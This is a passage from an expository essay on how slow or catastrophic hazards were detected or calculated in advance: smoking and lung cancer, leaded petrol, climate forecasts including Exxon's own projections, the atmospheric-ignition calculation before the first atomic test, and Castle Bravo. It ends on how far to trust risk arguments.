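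The figure of 14 is imprecise because it rests heavily on just two non-smokers among the cancer patients. With four, it would have been 7, and the usual formula for sampling error gives a range of roughly 3 to 59. Even so, Doll and Hill calculated that chance would produce such a gap between patients and controls less than once in a million tries. They also found that cancer was related to the amount smoked. Among the men who smoked, 26 per cent of the cancer patients had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5 per cent of the controls.

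Doll and Hill worried more about bias than chance. The almoners nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer, and might have pressed them harder about their smoking. Diagnostic errors provided a way to check. The almoners had interviewed 209 patients who were thought to have lung cancer but turned out not to. If the almoners had been exaggerating, they would have recorded these patients as smoking as heavily as the real cancer patients. Instead, their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

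Doll and Hill found no sign that inhaling increased a smoker's risk of lung cancer. About 62 per cent of the lung cancer patients who smoked said they inhaled, compared with 67 per cent of the controls, and the gap vanished when Doll and Hill compared the cancer patients with everyone else they had interviewed and adjusted for age and sex. They published the anomaly and concluded that smoking was "a factor, and an important factor" in producing lung cancer. They did not know which substance was responsible, and wondered about arsenic from insecticides sprayed on tobacco. Doll and Hill could measure the harm but not explain it, whereas Molina and Rowland explained how CFCs would destroy ozone before anyone observed the loss.

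Others had made such comparisons before Doll and Hill. In Germany in 1939, Franz Müller found 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer and 14 among 86 healthy men. A second German study followed in 1943. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that English-language scientists rarely cited either study until much later, partly because of the war. Wynder and Graham published a large American study earlier in 1950, with results similar to Doll and Hill's.

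### Following the doctors

A case-control study relies on sick people's memories. A cohort study avoids this by recording people's habits first and then waiting to see who falls ill. In 1951 Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire to British doctors, and 34,439 men gave usable answers. Doctors were easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practise. *The mortality of doctors in relation to their smoking habits* (Doll and Hill, 1954) reported the first results, which confirmed the excess of lung cancer among smokers.

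Doll and others kept following these men for fifty years, and more than 25,000 of them died in that time. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) gives these annual death rates, adjusted for age. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

| Deaths per 1,000 men a year | Lifelong non-smokers | Cigarette smokers | Ratio | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
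| Lung cancer | 0.17 | 2.49 | 14.6 | 2.3 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 0.11 | 1.56 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| Coronary heart disease | 6.19 | 10.01 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| All causes | 19.38 | 35.40 | 1.8 | 16.0 |

The ratio for lung cancer is very close to the 14 from the hospital interviews, though given the range of error, this was partly luck. The row for heart disease is more surprising. Smoking raised the death rate from heart disease by only about 60 per cent, but the disease is so common that this meant more extra deaths than from lung cancer. A hospital study would have had trouble finding this. Some of the control patients in the hospital interviews were probably there because they smoked, which would have made the odds ratio for lung cancer too low. Doll and Hill had written in 1950 that they knew of no reason why these patients should smoke unusually much or little.

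Epidemiologists noticed lung cancer first because it had been rare. Proctor writes in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* that doctors once took special notice of a single case, thinking they might never see another. If cigarettes had caused only heart disease, which was already common, the same number of deaths would have been much easier to overlook.

The cohort study also showed how long it takes to learn the full size of a slow hazard. During the 1950s, doctors in their seventies and eighties who smoked cigarettes died at only 1.16 times the rate of non-smokers. By the 1990s the ratio for that age group was 2.83. It rose largely because the older smokers of the 1950s had mostly taken up cigarettes late or smoked fewer of them, while those of the 1990s had smoked heavily since their youth. Doll and colleagues remark that even in the 1980s scientists greatly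 underestimated the eventual death toll, because nobody had yet followed a population of lifelong cigarette smokers until they died. They estimate that smoking eventually kills about half of persistent cigarette smokers.

### Fisher's objection

Neither kind of study could rule out *confounding*, in which a third factor produces a misleading link between two others. Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of the age, thought this might explain the whole finding. He smoked a pipe and advised the British tobacco manufacturers, but his argument deserves an answer regardless. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) described a colleague's finding that Britain had more divorces in years when it imported more apples. An experimenter can exclude such coincidences by assigning treatments at random, but nobody could order a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day and forbid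 another thousand to smoke. People choose whether to smoke, and Fisher suspected that some inherit genes that both incline them to cigarettes and make them prone to cancer.

The best reply was a piece of arithmetic. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), asked what a hidden factor X would have to be like if smoking did nothing. Suppose X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r, and that a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have it. Smokers would then get lung cancer more often than non-smokers by the ratio

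R = [1 + p₁(r − 1)] / [1 + p₀(r − 1)]

However large r is, R can't be greater than p₁/p₀. Smokers in the American studies had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so X would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If a tenth of non-smokers had the gene, at least nine tenths of smokers would need to have it. For heavy smokers the ratio was about 60, so even if every heavy smoker had X, no more than one non-smoker in sixty could have it. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, notes that nobody could suggest a plausible candidate for X.

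Genes do not change enough in twenty-five years to multiply a disease fifteenfold, and the rise in lung cancer effectively refuted Fisher's idea, according to *Causation, mediation and explanation*. Fisher had anticipated this argument and replied that lung cancer had increased faster in men, although smoking had increased more in women. But women had taken up cigarettes later, so many of their cancers were still to come. *Systematic review of the relationship between family history and lung cancer risk* reports that the chance that both male twins had lung cancer, given that one did, was 0.11 for identical pairs and 0.10 for fraternal pairs. If genes explained most of the disease, identical pairs should have shared it far more often than fraternal pairs.

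Fisher was right that repeating the hospital studies could not settle whether smoking caused lung cancer, since the same confounder could bias all of them. The cohort studies and Cornfield's calculation were different kinds of evidence. *The Case Against the Cigarette*, Lilienfeld's article in *The Nation*, described a cohort of 187,783 American men in which lung cancer killed 12.8 per 100,000 non-smokers a year and 127.2 per 100,000 regular cigarette smokers. By about 1960, anyone who still preferred the genetic theory had to assume that an unobserved gene had a remarkably strong effect.

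### Detection by counting the dead

Machines made cheap cigarettes possible in the late nineteenth century, and smoking them became common among young British men by the end of the First World War in 1918. Counting from then, the detection lag was about thirty-two years. Epidemiologists might have shortened it by ten years or so if they had followed up Müller's paper promptly, but most of the lag was latency, which faster science could not have reduced. In Doll and Hill's sample, lung cancer appeared 20 to 50 years after people started smoking.

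Official acceptance took longer. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) quotes Doll's surprise at the "great reluctance" of most cancer researchers and doctors to accept the conclusion. The Medical Research Council endorsed it in 1957, and the Royal College of Physicians followed with a widely read report in 1962. In the United States, the Surgeon General issued statements in 1957 and 1959, but the decisive document was the Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health* in 1964. Its committee had 25 case-control studies and seven cohort studies of lung cancer to consider. Smoking then declined slowly. Kinlen reports that under 30 per cent of British men smoked by 2005. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) puts tobacco deaths worldwide at more than 8 million a year.

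Epidemiology can help detect a slow poison that nobody suspects, but detecting it early is close to impossible unless people use the product on a small scale first. Cigarettes were already a mass habit when researchers began collecting such data. Every man in the upper row of Doll and Hill's table already had lung cancer when he entered the study, and by then millions of others had smoked for decades.

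Epidemiologists also need people with no exposure, or much less of it, for comparison. Only 29 of the 1,298 men in the 1950 study were non-smokers. If every man in London had smoked the same amount, Doll and Hill would have found no difference between patients and controls, however many people cigarettes were killing. Uniform exposure nearly hid the harm from lead in this way.

### A known poison in petrol

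Doctors had recognised lead poisoning since antiquity, and by the 1920s factory inspectors knew it well. It causes stomach pain, paralysis, convulsions and death. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, who later led the work on CFCs, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stops it from exploding too early in an engine. Leaded petrol first went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923, while Midgley was recovering from lead poisoning himself. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after breathing tetraethyl lead, and dozens more fell ill.

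The makers suspended sales, and the Surgeon General held a conference in May 1925. Everyone there agreed that concentrated tetraethyl lead was dangerous to workers, but not on whether the small amounts of lead in exhaust were dangerous too. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, also opposed its sale. The companies replied that the additive would save a great deal of oil and that nobody had shown any harm to the public.

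A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then examined 252 men, mainly drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. But the committee warned that longer use might lead to less obvious chronic disease, and it asked for further publicly funded investigation, which Congress never funded.

Collingridge used lead from cars as an example of a harm that people could not foresee while the technology was easy to change, but he was writing about the car of 1908. In 1925 people did foresee the harm, and leaded petrol had been on sale for only two years and was temporarily off the market. Henderson and Hamilton could not prove that low doses did harm, and nobody could have proved it in seven months. The committee treated the lack of proof as permission to continue.

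### What counts as a normal amount of lead

Over the next four decades the leading American authority on lead was Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive. He worked in an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe found lead even in Mexican villagers who lived far from cars and concluded that lead in the body was natural. He also found that people excrete much of the lead they absorb. He believed lead did no harm below a threshold of about 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood.

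The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology with no medical training. In the 1950s he had worked out the age of the Earth by comparing different forms of lead in meteorites. His samples contained so little lead that contamination from dust, paint, glassware and the chemists' hair at first swamped it. Patterson learned to filter the air, purify his chemicals and run blank samples through every step to measure how much lead the laboratory was adding. Like Lovelock, he had developed an unusual ability to measure something for reasons unrelated to public health.

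When Patterson applied these methods to the environment, he found that other laboratories had been measuring their own contamination. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he estimated that typical Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had shown only that this amount was common, not that it was natural. Even the Mexican villagers he studied had used pottery with lead glazes.

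Murozumi, Chow and Patterson then measured lead in old snow. Their paper, *Chemical concentrations of pollutant lead aerosols, terrestrial dusts and sea salts in Greenland and Antarctic snow strata* (1969), reported that lead in Greenland's snow had risen at least two-hundredfold since 800 BC, most steeply after 1940. Settle and Patterson's *Lead in Albacore* (1980) showed that canned tuna contained about 10,000 times the natural amount of lead, and that laboratories had missed this for decades because of analytical error. They pointed out that all the cells and people scientists had studied contained unnatural amounts of lead, including the supposedly clean controls.

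Patterson's measurements showed that everyone was exposed to lead, but not that the exposure made anyone ill. To show that it did, researchers had to compare people with more lead in their bodies to people with less.

### Needleman's milk teeth

Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist and paediatrician, needed a record of children's past exposure to lead. Most lead leaves the blood within months, so a blood test at age seven shows little about what a child swallowed or breathed at two. Teeth keep lead for much longer. *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels* (Needleman et al., 1979) measured lead in the dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, of milk teeth collected from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. None of the children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning.

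The researchers selected 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth and 100 with low levels, from the two ends of the range, for detailed testing. The testers did not know which group a child belonged to. The high-lead children scored about four points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and of understanding speech. Teachers, who also did not know the lead levels, had rated 2,146 children for problems such as distractibility and failure to follow instructions. These problems became more frequent as lead in the teeth increased.

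A doctor or parent would not notice a four-point drop in a child's IQ, since one child's score can vary that much between tests. Across a population, the effect is large. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if the whole distribution shifts down by four points, the share of children scoring below 70 rises from about 2.3 per cent to about 4.2 per cent.

Confounding was a harder problem for lead than for cigarettes. Poor children live in older houses with flaking lead paint and beside busier roads, and they may do worse at school for many other reasons. Cornfield's argument did not apply, because it only works when the difference in risk is too large for an ordinary confounder to explain. Needleman's team examined 39 other variables, including parents' IQ, education and social class, and the association with lead remained. Critics, some of whom the lead industry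 later hired as expert witnesses, objected to how Needleman had selected children and handled these variables. Two of them accused him of misconduct in 1991. Investigators found errors but no misconduct, and the association was still present after reanalysis.

Replication was more convincing than any defence of the original paper. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) pooled data on 1,333 children from seven cohorts in four countries. As blood lead rose from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre, IQ fell by 6.9 points. More than half of that loss, 3.9 points, occurred below 10 micrograms, an eighth of Kehoe's threshold.

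### The fall in blood lead

Americans began to use less leaded petrol before Needleman published. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so most new cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol, and the Environmental Protection Agency had also ordered refiners, on health grounds, to reduce lead. The reduction gave scientists something close to an experiment, because a national health survey happened to be taking blood samples between 1976 and 1980. *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest et al., 1983) found that the average fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the amount of lead that refiners put into petrol, and that changes in the sample or the laboratory could not account for the drop.

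The decline continued after the agency ordered much deeper cuts in 1985. *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (Pirkle et al., 1994) compared the 1976–1980 survey with one from 1988 to 1991 and found that blood lead had fallen 78 per cent, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms. Food companies had also stopped soldering cans with lead in those years, so petrol does not account for the whole fall. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, forty-two years after Needleman's paper and ninety-six after Henderson's warning.

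*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 each on average. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) attributes 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2019 to lead from all sources. This is about six times an earlier estimate by the Global Burden of Disease project, because it includes damage lead does to the heart and arteries other than by raising blood pressure. The true figure is very uncertain, but lead, like tobacco, may cause the most deaths through a common disease in which its role is hard to see.

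### Research paid for by the industry

The optimistic argument depends on the assumption that a richer and more capable society will learn more about its products. But the manufacturers of cigarettes and leaded petrol also grew rich from them, and spent some of the money on research that served their own interests.

The American tobacco companies set up their Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, after the main discovery. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the public relations adviser John W. Hill persuaded the company heads to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to spread doubt. Little (1960), the committee's scientific director, said in *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, a lecture to a local cancer association, that the committee had given independent scientists about $3.5 million in grants over six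 years. The purpose was plainer in a 1969 industry memo, which contained the sentence "Doubt is our product" and is quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

Some of the tobacco industry's research was weak. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts how the 1964 committee dismissed two studies in which the American Tobacco Company found no extra deaths among its workers. The company had compared them with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had no record of which workers smoked. But much of what the industry funded was good science on other questions. Proctor (2014), in *Cigarette makers pioneered many of our black arts of disinformation*, claims that ten Nobel prizes resulted from research that companies funded to distract from smoking. If he is right, the money added to knowledge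 while helping to keep smokers confused about cigarettes.

It is hard to say how many years of delay this caused. Cornfield and colleagues thought in 1959 that scientists would already regard the evidence as beyond dispute if it had concerned a new product without a large industry behind it. Berridge (2006), in *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*, warns against explaining the whole history of British policy by denial and delay. Governments also had to consider that smoking was popular and a valuable source of tax. The companies mainly lengthened the action lag. They could not prevent detection, because the Medical Research Council had paid for Doll and Hill's study before the campaign began.

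The lead industry did more than the tobacco industry to hinder detection. It began funding research in the 1920s, when the effects of low doses were still an open question, and for decades almost nobody else in the United States paid to study them. Kehoe looked for illness in adult workers at high doses and treated contaminated people as normal, so even accurate results were unlikely to reveal a small loss of intelligence in children. Patterson lost funding from the oil industry after publishing his 1965 paper.

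Wealth from technology did produce ignorance in both cases, though technical capability was not to blame. A society that can make tetraethyl lead can also measure lead in a tooth, provided someone without a stake in the answer pays for the measurement. The studies that settled these questions were not very expensive. Doll and Hill used four interviewers, and Needleman's team collected teeth that children had already lost.

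A company's private knowledge of a hazard also does little for its customers. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that whistleblowers and lawsuits brought out internal documents showing that tobacco companies knew smoking was dangerous and nicotine was addictive, and tried to hide both facts. Outside researchers published the first study of such documents in 1995. Three years later, a legal settlement with American states forced the industry to dissolve the research committee it had founded in 1954.

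## Climate models and nuclear tests: calculating harm in advance

Epidemiologists cannot detect a slow poison until some of its latency has passed. The only way to identify such a harm sooner is *advance calculation*, which means predicting it from theory before anyone can observe it. Molina and Rowland found the threat to the ozone layer this way. But someone must know the relevant laws and think to apply them to the right question, and a wrong answer can look as exact as a right one. The method's longest test so far is the forecast that burning coal and oil would warm the Earth.

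### Carbon dioxide, by hand and by computer

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Water vapour and carbon dioxide (CO2) absorb much of this radiation and send part of it back down. The physicist John Tyndall measured this absorption in a London laboratory in 1859. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who wanted to explain the ice ages, calculated how the temperature of the ground would change with more or less CO2 in the air. He did the calculation separately for each band of latitude and each season, and allowed for the extra water vapour that warmer air can hold. After about a year of work by hand, he concluded that doubling CO2 would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius.

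Arrhenius did not consider warming from CO2 a hazard. He expected a large rise in CO2 to take thousands of years at the rate people burned coal in 1896, and, living in Sweden, he liked the idea of a warmer climate. His physics was roughly right, but he could not have foreseen how much fuel people would burn.

Most of Arrhenius's colleagues also thought his physics was wrong. In 1900 Knut Ångström reported that removing a third of the CO2 from a tube hardly changed how much infrared it absorbed. The gas already seemed to be blocking all it could, so adding more should make no difference. The mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single sheet. Radiation passes from layer to layer until it reaches air thin enough to let it escape to space. Extra CO2 raises the height at which this happens. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the Earth loses less heat than it receives and warms until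 the two are equal again. Physicists did not establish this properly until the 1950s, so specialists found the central calculation credible only some sixty years after Arrhenius published it.

During the Cold War, governments funded much of the research that changed scientists' minds about CO2. The American armed forces wanted to know how infrared travels through thin air, partly to develop heat-seeking missiles. With money from the Office of Naval Research, the physicist Gilbert Plass used a computer to analyse the new measurements, and in 1956 he published an estimate that doubling CO2 would warm the planet by 3.6 degrees. Military money also supported studies of radioactive carbon, which showed how quickly the sea takes up CO2, and researchers later used fallout from bomb tests as a tracer for the same purpose. In 1958 Charles David Keeling began measuring CO2 on Mauna Loa in Hawaii as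 part of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide measurement programme that governments backed for scientific and strategic reasons. He found about 315 parts per million, and within a few years he could show that the figure was rising.

Climate models took their equations for moving air from weather forecasting. In 1950 a team that included the meteorologist Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann made the first computer weather forecasts on ENIAC, a machine the army had built to calculate the paths of shells. Each 24-hour forecast took about a day to compute. Forecasters could compare each prediction with the next day's weather, so they soon learned which simplifications still gave good forecasts. Climate modellers used the same methods but could not check their results as quickly.

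Syukuro Manabe, who joined a modelling group at the United States Weather Bureau in 1958, was one of the people who adapted these methods. In 1967 he and Richard Wetherald published a model of a single column of air reaching from the ground into the stratosphere. The program calculated how much radiation each layer absorbed and gave off. Wherever the temperature fell too steeply with height, it mixed the layers, as rising warm air does in reality. It repeated these steps until every layer was in balance. Doubling CO2 from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the ground by about 2.4 degrees, but by only 1.3 if water vapour wasn't allowed to increase.

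In the model, the upper part of the air column cooled as carbon dioxide increased. A brighter sun would have warmed the stratosphere along with the ground, so researchers could later use stratospheric temperatures to tell the two causes of warming apart. Balloons and satellites eventually recorded cooling there, although ozone loss caused some of it.

By 1979 the White House wanted to know whether to believe such results, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Charney to lead a panel of nine scientists. The panel compared models from Manabe's group with models from James Hansen's group at NASA. Doubling CO2 produced roughly 2 to 4 degrees of warming in these models, and the panel widened the range to 3 degrees, give or take 1.5, to allow for errors that both groups might share. It also looked for a neglected process that might cancel the warming but found none. It warned that the oceans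 would absorb heat and delay the warming, perhaps for decades, so a society that waited to feel it would already be committed to more.

If one has to choose a date, the hazard probably became credible to most specialists with the Charney report. That was long after heavy use of coal began, but before anyone could confidently identify the warming in the temperature record. The IPCC's 2021 estimate was still 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4. Computers had become many millions of times more powerful by then, which is hard to reconcile with the view that foresight grows in step with technical capability. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about clouds.

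### A worked example

Climate scientists measure the push that extra CO2 gives to the climate as *radiative forcing*, the change in the balance between the energy arriving from the sun and the energy leaving for space. A standard approximation for CO2, in watts per square metre, is

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/C0)

where C0 is the old concentration and C the new one. The logarithm appears because CO2 already absorbs nearly everything at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so additional gas acts mostly at the edges of those bands. Each doubling therefore adds the same amount, 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts.

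The air held about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and reached 420 in the early 2020s. This gives

5.35 × ln(420/280) = 5.35 × 0.405 ≈ 2.17 watts per square metre

To turn this into warming, one needs the *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. At Charney's central value of 3 degrees, each watt is worth 3 ÷ 3.7, or about 0.81 degrees, and the result is

2.17 × 0.81 ≈ 1.8 degrees

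Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees would give 0.9 to 2.6 degrees. The uncertainty in this calculation comes mainly from the sensitivity, since the forcing is well known.

The Earth had warmed by about 1.3 degrees Celsius when CO2 reached 420 parts per million. A fair test of the prediction has to allow for the oceans, which had not finished warming, for other greenhouse gases, which had added to the warming, and for sunlight-reflecting particles from dirty fuel, which had offset some of it.

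### How the forecasts fared

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 forecasts published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened afterwards. Ten matched the observed rate of warming within ordinary uncertainty. Four predicted too much warming and three too little.

A forecaster can get the rate of warming wrong by misunderstanding the climate or by misjudging future emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming in each forecast by the forcing its makers had assumed, and compared the result with the same ratio for the real Earth. They did not rerun the old models with real emissions. The ratios matched for 14 of the 17 forecasts.

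The most famous failure shows why the second test is fairer. Hansen presented three scenarios to Congress in 1988, and the one he thought most plausible overestimated the later warming by about 54 per cent. Much of the error came from assuming that methane and halocarbons, which include CFCs, would increase faster than they did. The Montreal Protocol was one reason they increased more slowly. When Hausfather and colleagues allowed for the slower increase, the forecast agreed with observations.

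But the rise from ten matches to fourteen may slightly overstate the models' accuracy. Scientists know past forcing less precisely than past temperature, so a wider range of results counts as a match on the second test. Hausfather and colleagues also scored each forecast, with 1 meaning perfect and 0 meaning no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests.

Some early successes were also partly luck. Four forecasts from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere responds to CO2 at once, which ignores the time the oceans take to warm and overstates the temperature rise. But they left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, which understates the rise, and the two omissions roughly cancelled. An accurate forecast therefore does not prove that the forecasters included every relevant process.

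Predicting the warming was still a considerable achievement. In the early 1970s many scientists thought the Earth had been cooling for decades, and nobody extending that trend would have predicted the warming that followed. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the world has warmed about as fast as the old models projected, while granting that climate sensitivity remains uncertain. But the comparison covers only the global average surface temperature. People suffer from particular floods, droughts and failed harvests, and a modeller can get the average right without being able to predict those.

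### What Exxon calculated

Oil companies made forecasts too. In 2015 journalists found internal memos showing that Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked every projection they could find in the company's records from 1977 to 2003. Most forecast the later warming accurately, and as a group they were at least as good as those of universities and governments. The company's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted when human-caused warming would first become detectable.

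Exxon's public statements differed from its scientists' projections. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses the company of exaggerating uncertainties, promoting the myth of global cooling and feigning ignorance about when warming would become measurable. The projections do not show how many executives believed the results, but the company could hardly claim that it had no way of knowing.

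Yet Exxon's projections agreed with those published in journals, and the Charney report had been public since 1979. Its conduct, unlike the lead industry's, therefore cannot have added much to the detection lag. If it caused delay, it did so by making established results look doubtful to voters and politicians, which would have lengthened the action lag. According to Supran and colleagues, the largest American oil and gas trade association had also known of the danger since at least the 1950s, the coal industry since at least the 1960s, and Total, General Motors and Ford since at least the 1970s. The optimistic argument depends on people acting on what they know, but some of the best-informed people had the most to lose from such action.

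Exxon's files also strengthen the case for the forecasts. The company had billions of dollars at stake and a strong reason to look for a mistake in the physics, but its scientists got the same answer as other scientists. They were a more sceptical audience than most theories face, though not a fully independent check, because some of the projections in the files came from outside models.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

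Climate modellers could check their predictions against later measurements, but the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to rule out in advance a disaster that nobody would have survived to measure. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how Edward Teller calculated that a bomb might be hot enough to start runaway nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. He took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. They concluded that this would not happen, and the United States tested the bomb in New Mexico in July 1945. A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained why in a secret report.

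Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. The burning can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. This radiation escapes instead of heating the air nearby because air is so transparent to it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the gain and the loss over a range of temperatures and compared them.

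Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, for instance that fast-moving nuclei react whenever they touch. Even so, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin was narrowest just above a hundred billion degrees, where the loss was about 1.6 times the gain. They estimated that heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would take over a thousand tonnes of fissile material, burned with perfect efficiency, compared with the roughly six kilograms of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

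This method is much safer than trying to find the true answer. Konopinski and his colleagues could be very wrong about nitrogen without endangering anyone, as long as they were wrong in the direction they had chosen. But they could not use this method to rule out a process they had not thought of. They acknowledged this at the end of the report, mentioning the remote chance of "some other less simple mode of burning" and calling for more work.

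The conclusion has held. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to set off the oceans. They found that the sea would need twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as it has, and then an explosion of twenty million megatons. But the people who tested the bomb in 1945 knew less. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that October that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts. The survival of the atmosphere is poor evidence that such calculations are reliable in general, since nobody would be here to record a failure.

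### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded an experimental hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Castle Bravo, remains the largest American nuclear test. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the predicted yield at 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield at 15, which is 2.1 to 2.5 times the prediction.

The usual explanation for Castle Bravo's unexpectedly large yield is that the bomb's designers left out a reaction. The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it makes tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert. But a fast neutron splits lithium-7 into tritium, helium and a slower neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about particle accelerators, gives a somewhat garbled version of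 this story. It also reports that *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Castle Bravo as an example of incomplete modelling.

The story is probably false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, explain why people found it easy to believe. Los Alamos scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. On the day of the test, one of them published a first estimate of how readily it produces tritium, and by July the laboratory had raised the figure more than sixfold. But physicists at Los Alamos later recalculated the explosion with modern programs and found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. At Bates and Chadwick's request, a colleague at Livermore checked this with that laboratory's own programs and got similar results.

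Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged something else, perhaps how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the details of the miscalculation remain classified, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. If Bates and Chadwick are right, Castle Bravo is more unsettling than the familiar version, in which the designers forgot a reaction and could correct the mistake by including it. Seventy years later, their successors can still only guess why the designers were wrong by a factor of more than two.

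The surprise was also less complete than the legend suggests. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, found a radiotelegram of 18 February 1954 in which Los Alamos gave 15 megatons as an upper limit. The designers did not expect that much, but thought safety planners should allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific task group, had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance based on an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet for the Defense Department, so they were hardly neutral about the test, but the telegram is good evidence because it predates the accident. The designers' upper limit was sound even though their best estimate was poor. Ogle planned for a very large explosion, much as Konopinski and his colleagues had relied on their worst case.

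The prediction of where Bravo's fallout would land was badly wrong. The explosion dug up a coral reef and carried the radioactive debris into the stratosphere. Within hours it was falling on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat were also irradiated. Kunkle and Ristvet reject the common explanations that the yield or a sudden change of wind was to blame. The winds differed from the forecast by only about ten degrees, and a later test of 7 megatons produced a cloud of nearly the same size, so islanders would have been contaminated even if Bravo had gone to plan. Scientists had foreseen the hazard and estimated the fallout before the test, partly by scaling up measurements from a surface explosion in Nevada that was thousands of times smaller.

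### How far to trust a calculation

When experts calculate that a disaster has one chance in a billion, they mean one in a billion if their argument is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that the argument itself may be wrong, and that for very small risks this possibility can matter more than the number at the end. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

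P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying the last two gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens. The total risk is then about a thousand times the argument's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

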